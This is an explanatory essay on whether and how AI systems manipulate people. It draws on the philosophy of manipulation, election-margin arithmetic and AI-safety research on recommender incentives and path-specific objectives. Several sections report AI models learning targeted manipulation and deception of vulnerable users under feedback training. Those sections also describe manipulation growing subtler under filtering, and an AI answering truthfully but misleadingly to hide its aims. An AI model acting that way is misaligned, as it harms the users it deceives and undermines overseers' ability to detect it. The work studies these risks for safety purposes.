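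The usual reply to the nudge argument relies on this difference between accident and purpose. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Jones may not deliberately bump his rival out of a crowded subway car. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Douglas quotes, say that deliberately shaping a choice imposes one agent's will on another, even when accidental influences would have been just as strong. Douglas also notes that a nudge usually pushes people in a new direction, since there would be no reason to rearrange the shelf if it had no chance of doing so.

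This is a good reply to Jones, who could have held on to the rail and left any bumps to chance. A powerful AI may not have that option. Imagine that Jones knew, for every spot in the car, whom he would push out at the next stop if he stood there. He would still have to stand somewhere. He could choose his spot without regard to the interview, which would be better than what he did. But he could no longer call the result an accident, and if he would push somebody out wherever he stood, he would need some other reason to choose one spot over another. An AI that can predict the effect of each possible answer is in this position whenever somebody asks it a question.

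### One adviser and millions of people

Unlike a valet, who has one employer, chatbots serve a large share of the public. *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which 49% of American adults said they use chatbots and 44% said they use ChatGPT. Only 8% consulted chatbots about voting before the midterms, according to *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), and Lee adds that 40% of that group asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that some chatbots do recommend candidates.

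A small influence can decide a close election. In Mississippi, Scott Colom beat Cindy Hyde-Smith by 5,611 votes, 474,742 to 469,131 (Higham, 2026, *Closest Senate races in history as Scott Colom clinches victory*). Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two, so 2,806 switches, or 0.29% of the approximately 964,000 people who voted, would have reversed the result. If one adviser had talked to 44% of the voters, it would have needed to raise their chance of choosing Hyde-Smith by an average of about 0.66 percentage points.

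In the example with ten considerations, one extra consideration moves an undecided person from 50% to 62%. At that rate, an adviser would have to give one extra consideration to about 23,000 undecided voters, or one in 42 of all voters, to produce 2,806 switches. If Pew's national figures held in Mississippi, about 31,000 of the state's voters would have asked a chatbot how to decide. This doesn't mean that a chatbot could have decided the race. Those people used several different chatbots, many were probably already leaning one way, and the size of the shift is an assumption that experiments would have to test.

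Minnesota certified a margin of 322 votes in its 1st congressional district before a hand recount, according to CBS News' *Rep. Brad Finstad requests hand recount in Minnesota's 1st District*. The Green Papers' *2026 Contests Where No Candidate Received a Majority* lists 326,179 votes in all, so if 162 voters, about one in 2,000, had switched, they would have reversed the certified result.

Nobody would notice shifts of this size. A voter cannot compare the conversation she had with one she didn't have. A poll of 5,000 randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of more than one percentage point, several times the 0.29% that would have changed the result in Mississippi.

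Human advisers also influence elections, and many are biased, but their biases partly cancel. Suppose 10,000 advisers each speak to an equal share of the voters, and each shifts their listeners by three percentage points in a random direction, independently of the others. The whole electorate will typically shift by only about 0.03 points, because the average of independent random shifts shrinks with the square root of their number. If a single adviser speaks to everyone, the whole electorate shifts by three points, even if that adviser is no more biased than an ordinary newspaper columnist and has no wish to affect the election.

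### Too broad or too narrow

If an AI's designers defined interference broadly, as any effect on what people believe or want, the AI could not teach, warn or advise anyone. Even true information can change what a person wants, as Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. If they defined it narrowly, as lying, threatening and a list of known tricks, the adviser with ten considerations would obey the rule and still choose the outcome. Armstrong thinks no list could be complete if an AI could convince anyone of anything in an hour of gentle, enjoyable conversation. He concludes that the AI would have to work out what people truly value, which is a much larger task than avoiding tricks.

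*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows the same dilemma in a mathematical model where an AI's actions can change a person's preferences. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. The AI can show them to him or do nothing. Bob rates being shown them at −100 before he is converted and +100 afterwards. If the AI maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he rates it at each moment, it loses 100 points the first time it shows him the theories and gains 100 every time after that. It is ahead by the third time, so it converts him.

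To prevent this, the designers could require Bob's preferences to develop exactly as they would have if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues found that in most of their examples, this made doing nothing the only optimal behaviour. They also tried a more permissive rule, which lets the AI influence Bob only if every version of him would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Since the two Bobs disagree completely, the AI again does nothing. In all, they compared eight definitions of what the AI should aim for, and each either allowed undesirable influence or was impractically cautious.

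The same model would also fit piano lessons, which a child may hate at first and later be glad of, and many parents would approve of those. So the numbers don't show that converted Bob's opinion should be discounted because the AI produced it. Carroll and colleagues accept that the correct answer may depend on facts that the model leaves out. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage to help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it. But human helpers can seldom tell in advance which few remarks will determine what someone thinks, and they reach far fewer people than an AI does.

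## The view that manipulation lies in how influence works on the mind

Philosophers have tried to supply the missing theory, usually by looking at how an influence works on a person's mind. If manipulation always worked through the same mental process, designers could forbid an AI to trigger that process, much as they can forbid it to lock people up. Philosophers have proposed several such processes since the 1970s, but none fits all the ordinary cases, and Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, still finds no wide philosophical theory of manipulation. Whether a completely honest and extremely persuasive AI counts as manipulative also depends on which proposal is used.

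### Going around reason

The simplest proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. If subliminal advertising worked as well as people fear, a "Drink Coke" message too brief to notice could send a cinema audience to the counter without anybody deciding to go. That would clearly be manipulation, and so would hypnosis and conditioning if they were as powerful as they are in films. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind of manipulation, which engages motives that people do not know they have.

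The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason leaves out too many cases. When Irving nags Tonya or makes her feel guilty, she still deliberates, and she gives in because of what he has added to her deliberation. A rule against bypassing reason would stop an AI from hypnotising people but would let it use all of Irving's tactics.

Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation makes the definition too broad. Joseph Raz holds roughly this view when he writes that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A gruesome film about texting while driving may tell a driver nothing new and work entirely through horror, but it is not obviously manipulative. The same is true of wearing a good suit to an interview, or asking a child to imagine being the one who gets teased.

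Defenders of this view can naturally revise it by saying that emotions can be part of good reasoning. Horror, for example, is a rational response to a car crash. This is plausible, but they then have to distinguish appeals to emotion that are good reasoning from those that are manipulation, which is very close to the original question.

### Influence that people do not notice

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator sets out to secretly influence someone's decisions by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is hidden if people are not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting them. Persuasion is open, and so is coercion, since a robber wants the victim to notice the gun.

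Lying is one way to influence people covertly. For example, someone who wants a partner to clean the house might invent a visit from the partner's mother. Framing a choice or quietly playing on someone's feelings can also be covert, even without a false statement. Susser and colleagues consider it plausible that a cafeteria manipulates its customers by putting the salads at eye level, because this influences customers without their awareness. They do not think a nutrition label is manipulative, because it encourages people to stop and think.

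The definition suits digital technology especially well. Data about a person can show which fears or hopes would move them, and when. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents that described detecting when teenage users felt "defeated", "anxious" or "useless". Facebook said it had never targeted advertisements this way. If a company did, a girl who saw a skin cream advertisement on a bad afternoon would have no way of knowing why it appeared then.

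But when a teenager asks for a new phone forty times in a week, the parent knows what the teenager wants and how the teenager is trying to get it. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as obvious. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases somebody has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed, and that when we call a person manipulative for doing this often, we mean that they often try to manipulate. This may be right about a clumsy guilt trip, but nagging works only because the parent notices it. Other philosophers say that a manipulator must hide an intention, rather than a strategy. Iago, the villain of Shakespeare's *Othello*, does this when he poses as Othello's friend, but the teenager doesn't.

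The best argument for counting influence as manipulation only if it is hidden is that people can usually deal with influence they know about. Once someone realises that a salesman is flattering them, they can take the flattery into account, and the decision they reach is still their own. Susser and colleagues use this to explain why people do not feel constantly manipulated although others influence them all the time. The explanation works well for humans, whose tricks mostly lose some of their force when exposed, but we cannot assume that an AI's tricks will too.

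### Reasoning that goes wrong

Other philosophers accept that manipulated people still reason, but hold that the manipulator makes them reason badly. Jason Hanna says that at least some manipulators intentionally use non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which it can do without bypassing anyone's rationality. Massimo Renzo holds that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason.

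These accounts handle the gruesome film well. Most drivers who text probably underestimate the danger, and horror brings them closer to taking it as seriously as the facts warrant. The difficulty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that there are many kinds of reasons. Suppose an AI talks a violinist out of a precarious career and into accountancy. She now responds better to prudential reasons and worse to the reasons she cared about, and someone has to decide which kind should count.

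Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, is more specific. He compares the manipulator to someone adjusting another person's "psychological levers", of which the main ones are belief, desire and emotion. Each has an ideal setting:

- People should believe what is true, and in making a decision they should attend to all the truths relevant to it and no others.
- Their desires should match their own view of what they have most reason to do. Noggle recounts a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. He had acquired a desire to move without thinking he had any reason to.
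- Their emotions should suit the situation and should draw their attention to things in proportion to how much those things matter.

On this account, manipulating someone means trying to move a lever away from its ideal setting. This doesn't require lying. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. The reminder is true, but it has nothing to do with the holidays.

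The account also explains why nobody can define manipulation by listing forbidden techniques. Conditioning can be brainwashing or therapy that brings a patient's desires into line with their beliefs. Describing starving children in vivid detail can exploit someone's pity or make them feel as much as the suffering deserves. Noggle calls the benign cases "non-rational counselling". In these cases, the influencer means to move the other person's beliefs, desires or emotions toward what the influencer thinks ideal for that person, while a manipulator means to move them away from it. Hanna would use an objective standard instead. Anne Barnhill's similar definition adds that the person falls short of the ideals in ways that are typically, or in the present case probably, against their self-interest.

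### Pressure, and attempts to combine it with trickery

Peer pressure is a problem for the view that manipulation is trickery. Suppose a boy's friends tell him, truthfully, that they will think less of him if he won't smoke. His belief is true and relevant, and his worry is appropriate if he values their friendship. It is hard to identify any faulty belief, desire or emotion that his friends have caused.

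Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion. They describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Refusing would be awkward and difficult, but not difficult enough for the pressure to count as coercion. This description also fits nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail, but not Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello. Most philosophers who discuss pressure say only that it is one form of manipulation.

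Joel Rudinow (1978) therefore joined the two accounts with an "or". He began with a definition that covered deception, pressure, and playing on a supposed weakness. He then argued that pressure is manipulative only if the manipulator aims it at a weakness supposed to make the other person unable to resist, so he dropped pressure as a separate item. The resulting definition covers many more cases than either account alone, but it doesn't explain why anyone would use the same word for Iago's lies and a teenager's nagging.

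In a 2025 book, Robert Noggle argues that all manipulators get people to make mistakes. In his view, trickery leads to a faulty belief, desire or emotion, while pressure leads to akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgement. For example, a parent might think a new phone is a bad idea but buy it anyway to stop a teenager's nagging. But a parent might also judge, correctly, that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone. That parent has made no mistake, yet the teenager still seems to have manipulated them. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on manipulation, Noggle says it remains to be seen whether his claim about akrasia will convince people.

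### An honest AI that almost nobody can resist

Suppose a town with 10,000 voters is holding a referendum on a dam, and 6,000 of them oppose it. Voters can discuss the dam with an AI that tells them at the start of every conversation that it favours the dam and intends to persuade them. It says only true things, and anyone can stop listening. Of the opponents who listen to its full case, 95% change their minds. If 2,000 opponents do that, 1,900 switch and the dam wins by 5,900 votes to 4,100.

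The AI's success rate alone does not show that it is doing anything wrong. Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime convinces almost everyone who follows it, and nobody accuses him of manipulation. But Euclid could not have produced an equally convincing proof that there is a largest prime. Suppose the AI could instead have turned 95 of every 100 supporters against the dam, also by saying only true things.

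Whether it manipulates the voters depends on the account and on details that the story leaves open:

| Account | The AI manipulates the voters if | It does not if |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | its words move them without their deliberating | they think over what it says |
| Non-rational influence | its tone, timing or stories do some of the work | only its arguments move them |
| Hidden influence | they cannot easily tell how it is exploiting their weaknesses | it reveals its methods as well as its purpose |
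| Impaired response to reasons | it deliberately makes them weigh the reasons badly | it helps them weigh the reasons well |
| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | it uses truths it thinks irrelevant, or stirs feelings it thinks unwarranted | it thinks the truths relevant and the feelings apt |
| Pressure | it makes refusal unpleasant, for example by seeming hurt | they can refuse at no cost |
| Trickery or weakness (Rudinow) | it plays on a weakness, such as a dread of seeming selfish | it relies on no such weakness |
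| Mistake (Noggle, 2025) | they come to hold a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or vote against their own judgement | they make no mistake |

The case against the AI is weakest on the bypassing and pressure accounts, because the voters deliberate and are free to leave. Measuring pressure instead by how hard an influence is to resist would mean counting Euclid's proofs as pressure. The case against the AI is strongest if every non-rational influence counts as manipulation, but by that standard nearly every good speaker is also manipulative.

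Susser and colleagues count an influence as hidden if the person is not conscious of the strategy, so the AI would have to disclose more than its purpose. It may have brought up the flood of 1962 with one voter because it worked out that her grandmother lost a house in it. If it told her this too, its influence would no longer be hidden. But she might still change her mind, and the influence would then no longer count as manipulation even though the explanation had no effect on her decision. A defender can answer that she has now had a fair chance to resist. That is a reasonable answer for voters who are able to use the chance, but the AI's success rate suggests that few of them are.

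Disclosure also affects whether the AI may leave things out. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob arguing about abortion. Anna gives only accurate and relevant reasons for a view she sincerely holds, but she deliberately avoids some facts about fetal development because she thinks they would mislead Bob into disagreeing. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation", but only if Bob has no compelling reason to expect her to hold such facts back. Jurors and customers do have such a reason, because jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some information from them and customers know that a salesman will not list a product's faults. The voters likewise know that the AI is arguing for the dam, so its omissions fall outside Breakey's definition, though Breakey says they could still be wrong. If the same AI presented itself as an impartial adviser,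 it would be in Anna's position. It could excuse its omissions by lack of time in a short conversation, but not over many long ones.

Gorin seems to have this kind of case in mind when he speaks of influence that fails to track reasons, since the AI could have won for either side, regardless of which had the better reasons. But Gorin requires the failure to be deliberate. An AI that examined the plans and concluded that the dam was a good idea chose its side for reasons, however well it would have argued for the other. On Noggle's earlier account, this AI is giving counsel, but on the later one it has manipulated the voters if supporting the dam is a mistake, and only then, which is the question the town was holding the referendum to decide. Most of these definitions also require an intention, and philosophers dispute whether machines can have one.

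So under most of these definitions, an AI could obey a ban on manipulation and still determine the result of the vote. People who find this troubling might say the town has lost its autonomy whether or not anyone manipulated it. That raises the question of how closely manipulation and the loss of autonomy are connected.

### Buss's argument

Sarah Buss (2005) denies that the wrong of manipulation has much to do with autonomy. She points out that manipulators usually depend on their victims' ability to choose, as Iago depends on Othello to decide for himself what to do about Desdemona. She concludes that victims who still make their own choices are still autonomous.

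Buss thinks autonomous people would agree to let others manipulate them, because manipulation is extremely common and often harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love. Courtship often involves, and may even require, behaviour that one could fairly call manipulation.

Her critics can answer that autonomy takes more than making a choice. In one of Noggle's cases, a swindler claims to be a policeman investigating a dishonest bank teller, asks his victim to withdraw her life savings, and then disappears with the money. The victim chose to withdraw it, but his lie made her defeat her own plans for it, and it is natural to call that a loss of autonomy. This reply is convincing about lies and also works for pressure, but it helps much less in the case of the AI in the town, which tells no lies and puts no pressure on anyone.

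The critics can argue that influence lovers would happily consent to is not wrongful manipulation. Greenspan suggests that autonomy is less central in small-scale personal relationships, although it still sets important limits there. If so, courtship is a poor guide to how an AI may treat an electorate. Two people who flirt are also roughly equally good at it, and neither is making decisions for a town.

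For Breakey, manipulation can fail to respect a person's autonomy without reducing it, which avoids Buss's first point. Anna leaves Bob able to choose, but she doesn't respect him as someone capable of judging the evidence, and he never agreed to let her filter it. The account also explains why an AI that filtered the news for everyone's benefit would be doing something wrong. But an AI that announces its purpose and lets people leave comes close to having their consent.

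Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, side with Buss against Susser and colleagues. They imagine an app called Breakthrough, which helps its users throw off social expectations and live by goals they have examined for themselves. Cordula uses it constantly. She drops several old friends because those friendships now seem merely conventional, and trains for a triathlon. She is autonomous by two leading philosophical standards, since she can evaluate her motives in light of her other beliefs, responds to reasons for and against what she does, and approves of her new life. Yet the app seems to have an excessive and illegitimate influence on her, and Klenk and Hancock conclude that it has manipulated her without making her less autonomous.

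A reader might deny that the app manipulates Cordula, since it does openly what she installed it to do. Klenk and Hancock also have an argument that doesn't depend on her case. If people are autonomous only when they endorse their reasons, one can ask how they came to endorse them, and then how they came to accept the grounds for that endorsement. They could have been manipulated at any stage, and hardly anybody could meet a standard that required every stage to be free of manipulation. So an AI that checked whether people approved of their own values would not learn whether it had manipulated them into approving.

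### Helping Tonya keep her own decision

When Irving manipulates Tonya into staying away from her abusive partner, he supports a decision she made autonomously. If manipulation were wrong only because it undermined autonomy, it would be hard to explain why he should help her honestly instead.

Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy could accept that Irving does nothing wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a more plausible answer, that he reduces her autonomy for the moment but increases it overall, so the wrong is real but the benefit outweighs it. Renzo instead explains the wrong by saying that a manipulator uses a person's ability to reason as a tool for his own ends. This is true even when his end is her happiness, because he does not leave her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

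The difference between these explanations matters for an AI. If autonomy is a quantity that can rise and fall, an AI that values it has a reason to manipulate people whenever this will make them more autonomous later. A teacher might trick one student into taking a course that improves her critical thinking, but an AI could do this repeatedly to a whole country. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it respect the autonomy of the person it is dealing with now, even when violating that autonomy could produce more of it. Renzo's explanation supports this restriction, but his definition still requires the AI to know what counts as responding well to one's reasons.

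Buss's argument leaves designers with an awkward choice between two accounts of autonomy. If autonomy means only making one's own choices, an AI that values it has little reason not to manipulate people, so the designers must forbid manipulation separately. If autonomy also requires true beliefs, sensible desires and fitting emotions, the AI must judge which ones people ought to have. That removes part of the appeal of letting humans run their own affairs, which was that the AI would not need to know what was good for them.

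Such judgements are also easy to abuse. In *Phishing for Phools*, the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire objects that they seem to infer manipulation from customers' choices that the two economists consider irrational, and she detects contempt for the decisions of poorer people. An AI could similarly conclude that only manipulation could explain why the 6,000 voters opposed the dam, and that changing their minds would restore their autonomy.

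Even perfect respect for how each person thinks would not be enough for self-governance. In another of Rudinow's examples, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward fakes a suicide attempt in front of a police officer. The psychiatrist realises the attempt is fake, but the hospital's rules oblige her to admit him because the officer requests it. He gets what he wanted without affecting her judgement. The political scientist William Riker studied similar tactics in politics, such as gerrymandering and attaching an amendment that will sink a bill. Suppose the AI had opposed the dam, and 5,900 voters wanted it anyway. If the AI controlled the ballot paper, it could offer a choice between a high dam, a low dam and no dam, with the most popular option winning. If the supporters split evenly, each design would get 2,950 votes and the 4,100 opponents would win, although every voter had reasoned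 well.

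## The view that manipulation lies in what the influencer is aiming at

Some people may object to the AI that won the referendum because it set out to get the dam built, regardless of how it affected the voters' reasoning. This suggests judging influence by the influencer's aim. On this view, an adviser may change people's minds as long as it isn't trying to steer them towards a particular conclusion for its own purposes. Jones could meet this standard by choosing his spot in the subway car without regard to the interview. The adviser with ten considerations could meet it by choosing four for their relevance, whichever option those four favoured.

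Rohin Shah applied the idea to the valet in a comment on *The limits of corrigibility*. The billionaire wants to learn what makes a charity good, and the valet gets him to focus on administrative costs. Shah sees nothing wrong with this if the valet does it because the billionaire is very frugal. He objects if the valet does it to make his own job of evaluating charities easier, although the billionaire could hear the same words in both cases.

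Unlike Noggle's account, this view would not require designers to decide which beliefs and desires people ought to have. But they would have to work out what it means for a machine to aim at anything, and then find out what a particular AI is aiming at.

### Four features of manipulation

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort earlier definitions by four features and ask how anyone could measure each in a machine.

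| Feature | Question | A way to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Would changing the person raise the system's score? | Draw a diagram of causes and effects in its training | It is often unclear which diagram is right |
| Intent | Does the system act as if it planned the change? | See whether it behaves differently when the change no longer pays | Researchers have no agreed test for planning |
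| Covertness | Does the person know how the system is trying to change them? | Ask people, or test how well they understand the system | People may be mistaken, and asking can prompt them to say yes |
| Harm | Would the person have been better off without the system's action? | Compare the result with what would have happened otherwise | People disagree about which changes are bad |

Under their own definition, a system manipulates if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, and does so intentionally and covertly. They leave out harm because a political advertisement may threaten a voter's autonomy without doing the voter any measurable damage. They accept that some helpful nudges will then count as manipulation.

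The words "as if" are there because a system's behaviour may not match its incentives. A half-trained system may have an incentive to manipulate people but not yet have learned how. An untrained system has no score to raise, but its random initial settings might happen to make it covertly change people's beliefs in a systematic way. Carroll and colleagues want to call only the second system manipulative.

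Their treatment of covertness is less convincing. If people know about an influence and agree to it, they count it as persuasion. If people know about it, refuse, and give in anyway, they count it as coercion. The teenager who asks for a phone forty times would be coercing the parent, which is too strong a word for nagging. The definition would not cover the AI in the town if it told voters exactly how it meant to persuade them.

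They also discuss a stricter approach, which treats all intentional influence as manipulation, hidden or not. It would count the AI in the town as manipulative, but also every good tutor. They think this approach is easier to justify where the stakes are high and the system has a lot of freedom to affect people, because missing manipulation would do more harm there.

### Intent without a mind

A recommender system may not have intentions in the sense that people do. Some philosophers relax the requirement that a manipulator intend to manipulate. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors allow for a looser sense of "manipulation" that applies to machines. Marcia Baron argues that even human manipulators need not realise that they are manipulating, as long as they intend to get a result and are reckless about how they get it.

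Michael Klenk compares manipulation to negligence. In his view, a manipulator chooses a method because it works, without taking care that it helps people see their reasons. This view fits a click-maximising system very well, since a count of clicks doesn't record whether anyone had a good reason to click. The view is harder to apply to the AI in the town. That AI gives good arguments, but it may give them only because they work on these voters, and it might have used bad ones on others.

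Carroll and colleagues avoid questions about minds by defining intent through behaviour. They describe a proposal by Hal Ashton, a co-author, based on criminal law. A system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is the hardest to establish from outside. Kenton and others take another approach, asking whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. Suppose a recommender shows people angry political videos. Engineers could retrain it in a simulation where such videos never change anybody's tastes. If it then stopped showing them, it had probably been showing them for their effect on people's tastes.

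One objection to any purely behavioural test is that a goal can be invented to fit any behaviour. Whatever a system does, it would score perfectly on a goal that rewarded only that behaviour. Carroll and colleagues suggest counting only goals that describe the behaviour more briefly than a full list of what the system did. They apply this to a recommender that is just a table of fixed responses. If the table covertly influences everyone who uses it, in many different settings, "keep people watching" is a short description of its behaviour, and they call it manipulative. If it does so to one person in one setting and otherwise responds at random, they think it probably isn't manipulative, because any goal that picked out that single case would be as complicated as the table. This is a reasonable way to exclude coincidences, although it leaves open how much shorter the description has to be.

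They also mention a problem they cannot solve. An AI may divide up the mind differently from how people do, and influence some part of it that nobody has a concept for. Researchers looking for a plan to change beliefs or moods would then not recognise the AI's plan when they found it.

### A recommender drawn as a diagram

Incentives are easier to study than intentions because they depend on how designers score a system, which the designers know. The usual tool is a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop. The points they connect stand for the system's decisions, its score, and other facts about the world. An arrow into a decision comes from something the system knows when it decides.

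Suppose a video service recommends one video a day to Maya for two days and scores its recommender by her clicks. On the first day, she has a 60% chance of clicking on a gardening video and a 40% chance of clicking on an angry political one. Seeing a gardening video doesn't change her tastes. Seeing a political one raises her chance of clicking on a political video the next day to 90%, whether or not she clicks on the first. On the second day, the recommender shows whichever kind she is then more likely to click.

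| Video shown today | Expected clicks today | Expected clicks tomorrow | Score | Score if it ignores the change in her tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Politics | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The recommender shows her politics today, although she prefers gardening, because this makes her easier to please tomorrow. In the diagram, one route from today's choice to the score runs through today's clicks. Another runs through her preferences:

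today's choice → tomorrow's preferences → tomorrow's clicks → score

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt and others, gives an exact test for what it calls an instrumental control incentive. The test compares two expected scores under the system's best policy. The first is the expected value of U, the system's actual score. The second is the expected value of U(X*ₐ*), the score if some variable X had the value it would have had under a different action, *a*, while the system's real action still determined everything else. If the two expected values differ, the system has a control incentive over X. Here, the best policy is to show politics today, with a score of 1.3. If Maya's preferences then turned out as though she had seen gardening, the score would be at most 1.0, so the recommender has a control incentive over her preferences.

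A diagram allows such an incentive only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. Designers can therefore rule out an incentive from the arrows alone. Whether the system acts on an incentive also depends on the numbers. If the political video raised Maya's chance of clicking on politics to only 70%, showing it would score 1.1, and the recommender would choose gardening. The recommender would still score higher if it could change her tastes without spending a day on politics, so the incentive would remain.

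Removing any arrow along the chain removes the incentive. For example, if the service scored only today's clicks, the recommender would show gardening. Carroll and colleagues note that systems which plan over long periods have more opportunities to manipulate, since radicalizing someone takes more than one video. But without looking ahead, a recommender also couldn't introduce Maya to a long series she would enjoy.

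### Taking preferences out of the score

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to let a system look ahead without rewarding it for changing people. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it, and give a person's political beliefs as an example. Ranking such beliefs from best to worst may be impossible or wrong, and even if designers could write down a ranking, people might not trust them to do so. They therefore leave the beliefs unranked and remove the system's incentive to control them.

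The method has three steps:

- Choose a default action, such as recommending a video at random.
- Estimate how the delicate part would develop if the system took that action.
- Score every other action as though the delicate part had developed in that way, whatever the action really does to it.

The system then gets no credit for raising its score by changing people's preferences, but still gets credit for its other effects on the score. The simplest version assumes that preferences stay as they are. In Maya's case, it gives the last column of the table, where politics scores 1.0 and gardening 1.2. The recommender now has no reason to give up clicks today to change her preferences. It still responds when they change for other reasons. If an election gets Maya interested in politics, the recommender will start from her new tastes the next day and recommend political videos.

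Farquhar and colleagues also show this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round is worth 1 point. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its score as though the person stayed put, so it takes the long way. But if the person has already fallen in, it takes the short way. In a version where the agent makes a random move 10% of the time, it sometimes pushes the person in by accident and then deliberately takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues say this is often what designers want. It is more worrying when the thing the agent might change by accident is someone's beliefs. If an AI like this radicalised a person by accident, it would go on to serve the person according to their new beliefs,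 and would have no incentive to undo the change.

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the method in a simulated recommendation service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the best-performing recommenders replaced the worst. Three versions of the path-specific objective all reduced the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. These versions did not reduce the recommenders' effect on users' loyalty. The researchers intended this, because they consider it fair to win loyalty through good service.

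Preferences still drifted. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift, and accurate recommenders caused more because they kept showing people what they already liked. If someone began with a 60% chance of clicking on politics, a recommender not aimed at changing her preferences would show her politics because she liked it, and her interest would still rise.

So the method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning unlikely to be harmed unless somebody is trying to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable part to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think for themselves and influences pull them in many directions. That is plausible for a public with thousands of newspapers and neighbours,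 but less so if a large share of it consults the same adviser. Farquhar and colleagues admit that stability is hard to prove.

Designers also cannot observe what Maya would do tomorrow if she saw the political video but kept the tastes she would have had without it, so they have to estimate it. Beyond a single time step, they cannot identify these effects from experiments alone and need a simulation or further assumptions. The result also depends on the default they choose, that is, on what they assume people would have wanted without the AI.

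### Manipulation that nobody asked for

An incentive in a diagram would matter little if trained systems seldom acted on it. Williams and Carroll (2024) tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would do so in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use. Simulated users supplied the score through feedback such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception, although nobody had told them to manipulate anyone.

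In one condition, only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

Manipulating even such a small group can raise a model's average score. Suppose an honest reply scores an average of 0.60 with every user, while a manipulative one scores 0.90 with the vulnerable 2% and only 0.20 with the others, who notice and resent it. The model then gets an average of about 0.21 if it manipulates everybody, 0.60 if it manipulates nobody, and 0.606 if it can tell the users apart and manipulates only the vulnerable ones. The gain is tiny, but the score includes no penalty for manipulation. The manipulation is also easy to miss, because an inspector who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

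Williams and Carroll found that more safety training, or a second AI that filters out bad replies during training, helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. The experiment is now two years old, and because its users were simulated, it doesn't show how often real people would fall for such tactics. But it does show that a designer's good intentions are not enough, since a model could learn to manipulate some customers even if the company only wanted to satisfy them.

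### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

A user who cannot inspect an AI's training could ask the AI about its aims. Paul Christiano proposed this in his reply to Armstrong's valet example. He says he would not want his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation, so he would ask it what it was trying to achieve. If it answered that it wanted him to believe X, he would tell it not to influence his beliefs in ways he didn't currently endorse, and it would change its behaviour.

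An AI could continue only by ignoring him or lying. Christiano expects that a few related questions would then expose an inconsistency, unless the AI kept up an elaborate set of lies. He likes the test because it replaces a vague question with a more precise one. People may disagree about whether a friendly conversation was manipulative, but an AI that answers frankly is very different from one that goes to great lengths to hide what it is doing.

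Armstrong thought this was better than other versions of corrigibility he had seen, but he pointed out that true answers can easily mislead. A scheming valet could truthfully say that he was trying to let the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities. Armstrong also thought the test was little help in the case of the billionaire who wants to learn about charities, because the AI has to work out what he values before it can help him.

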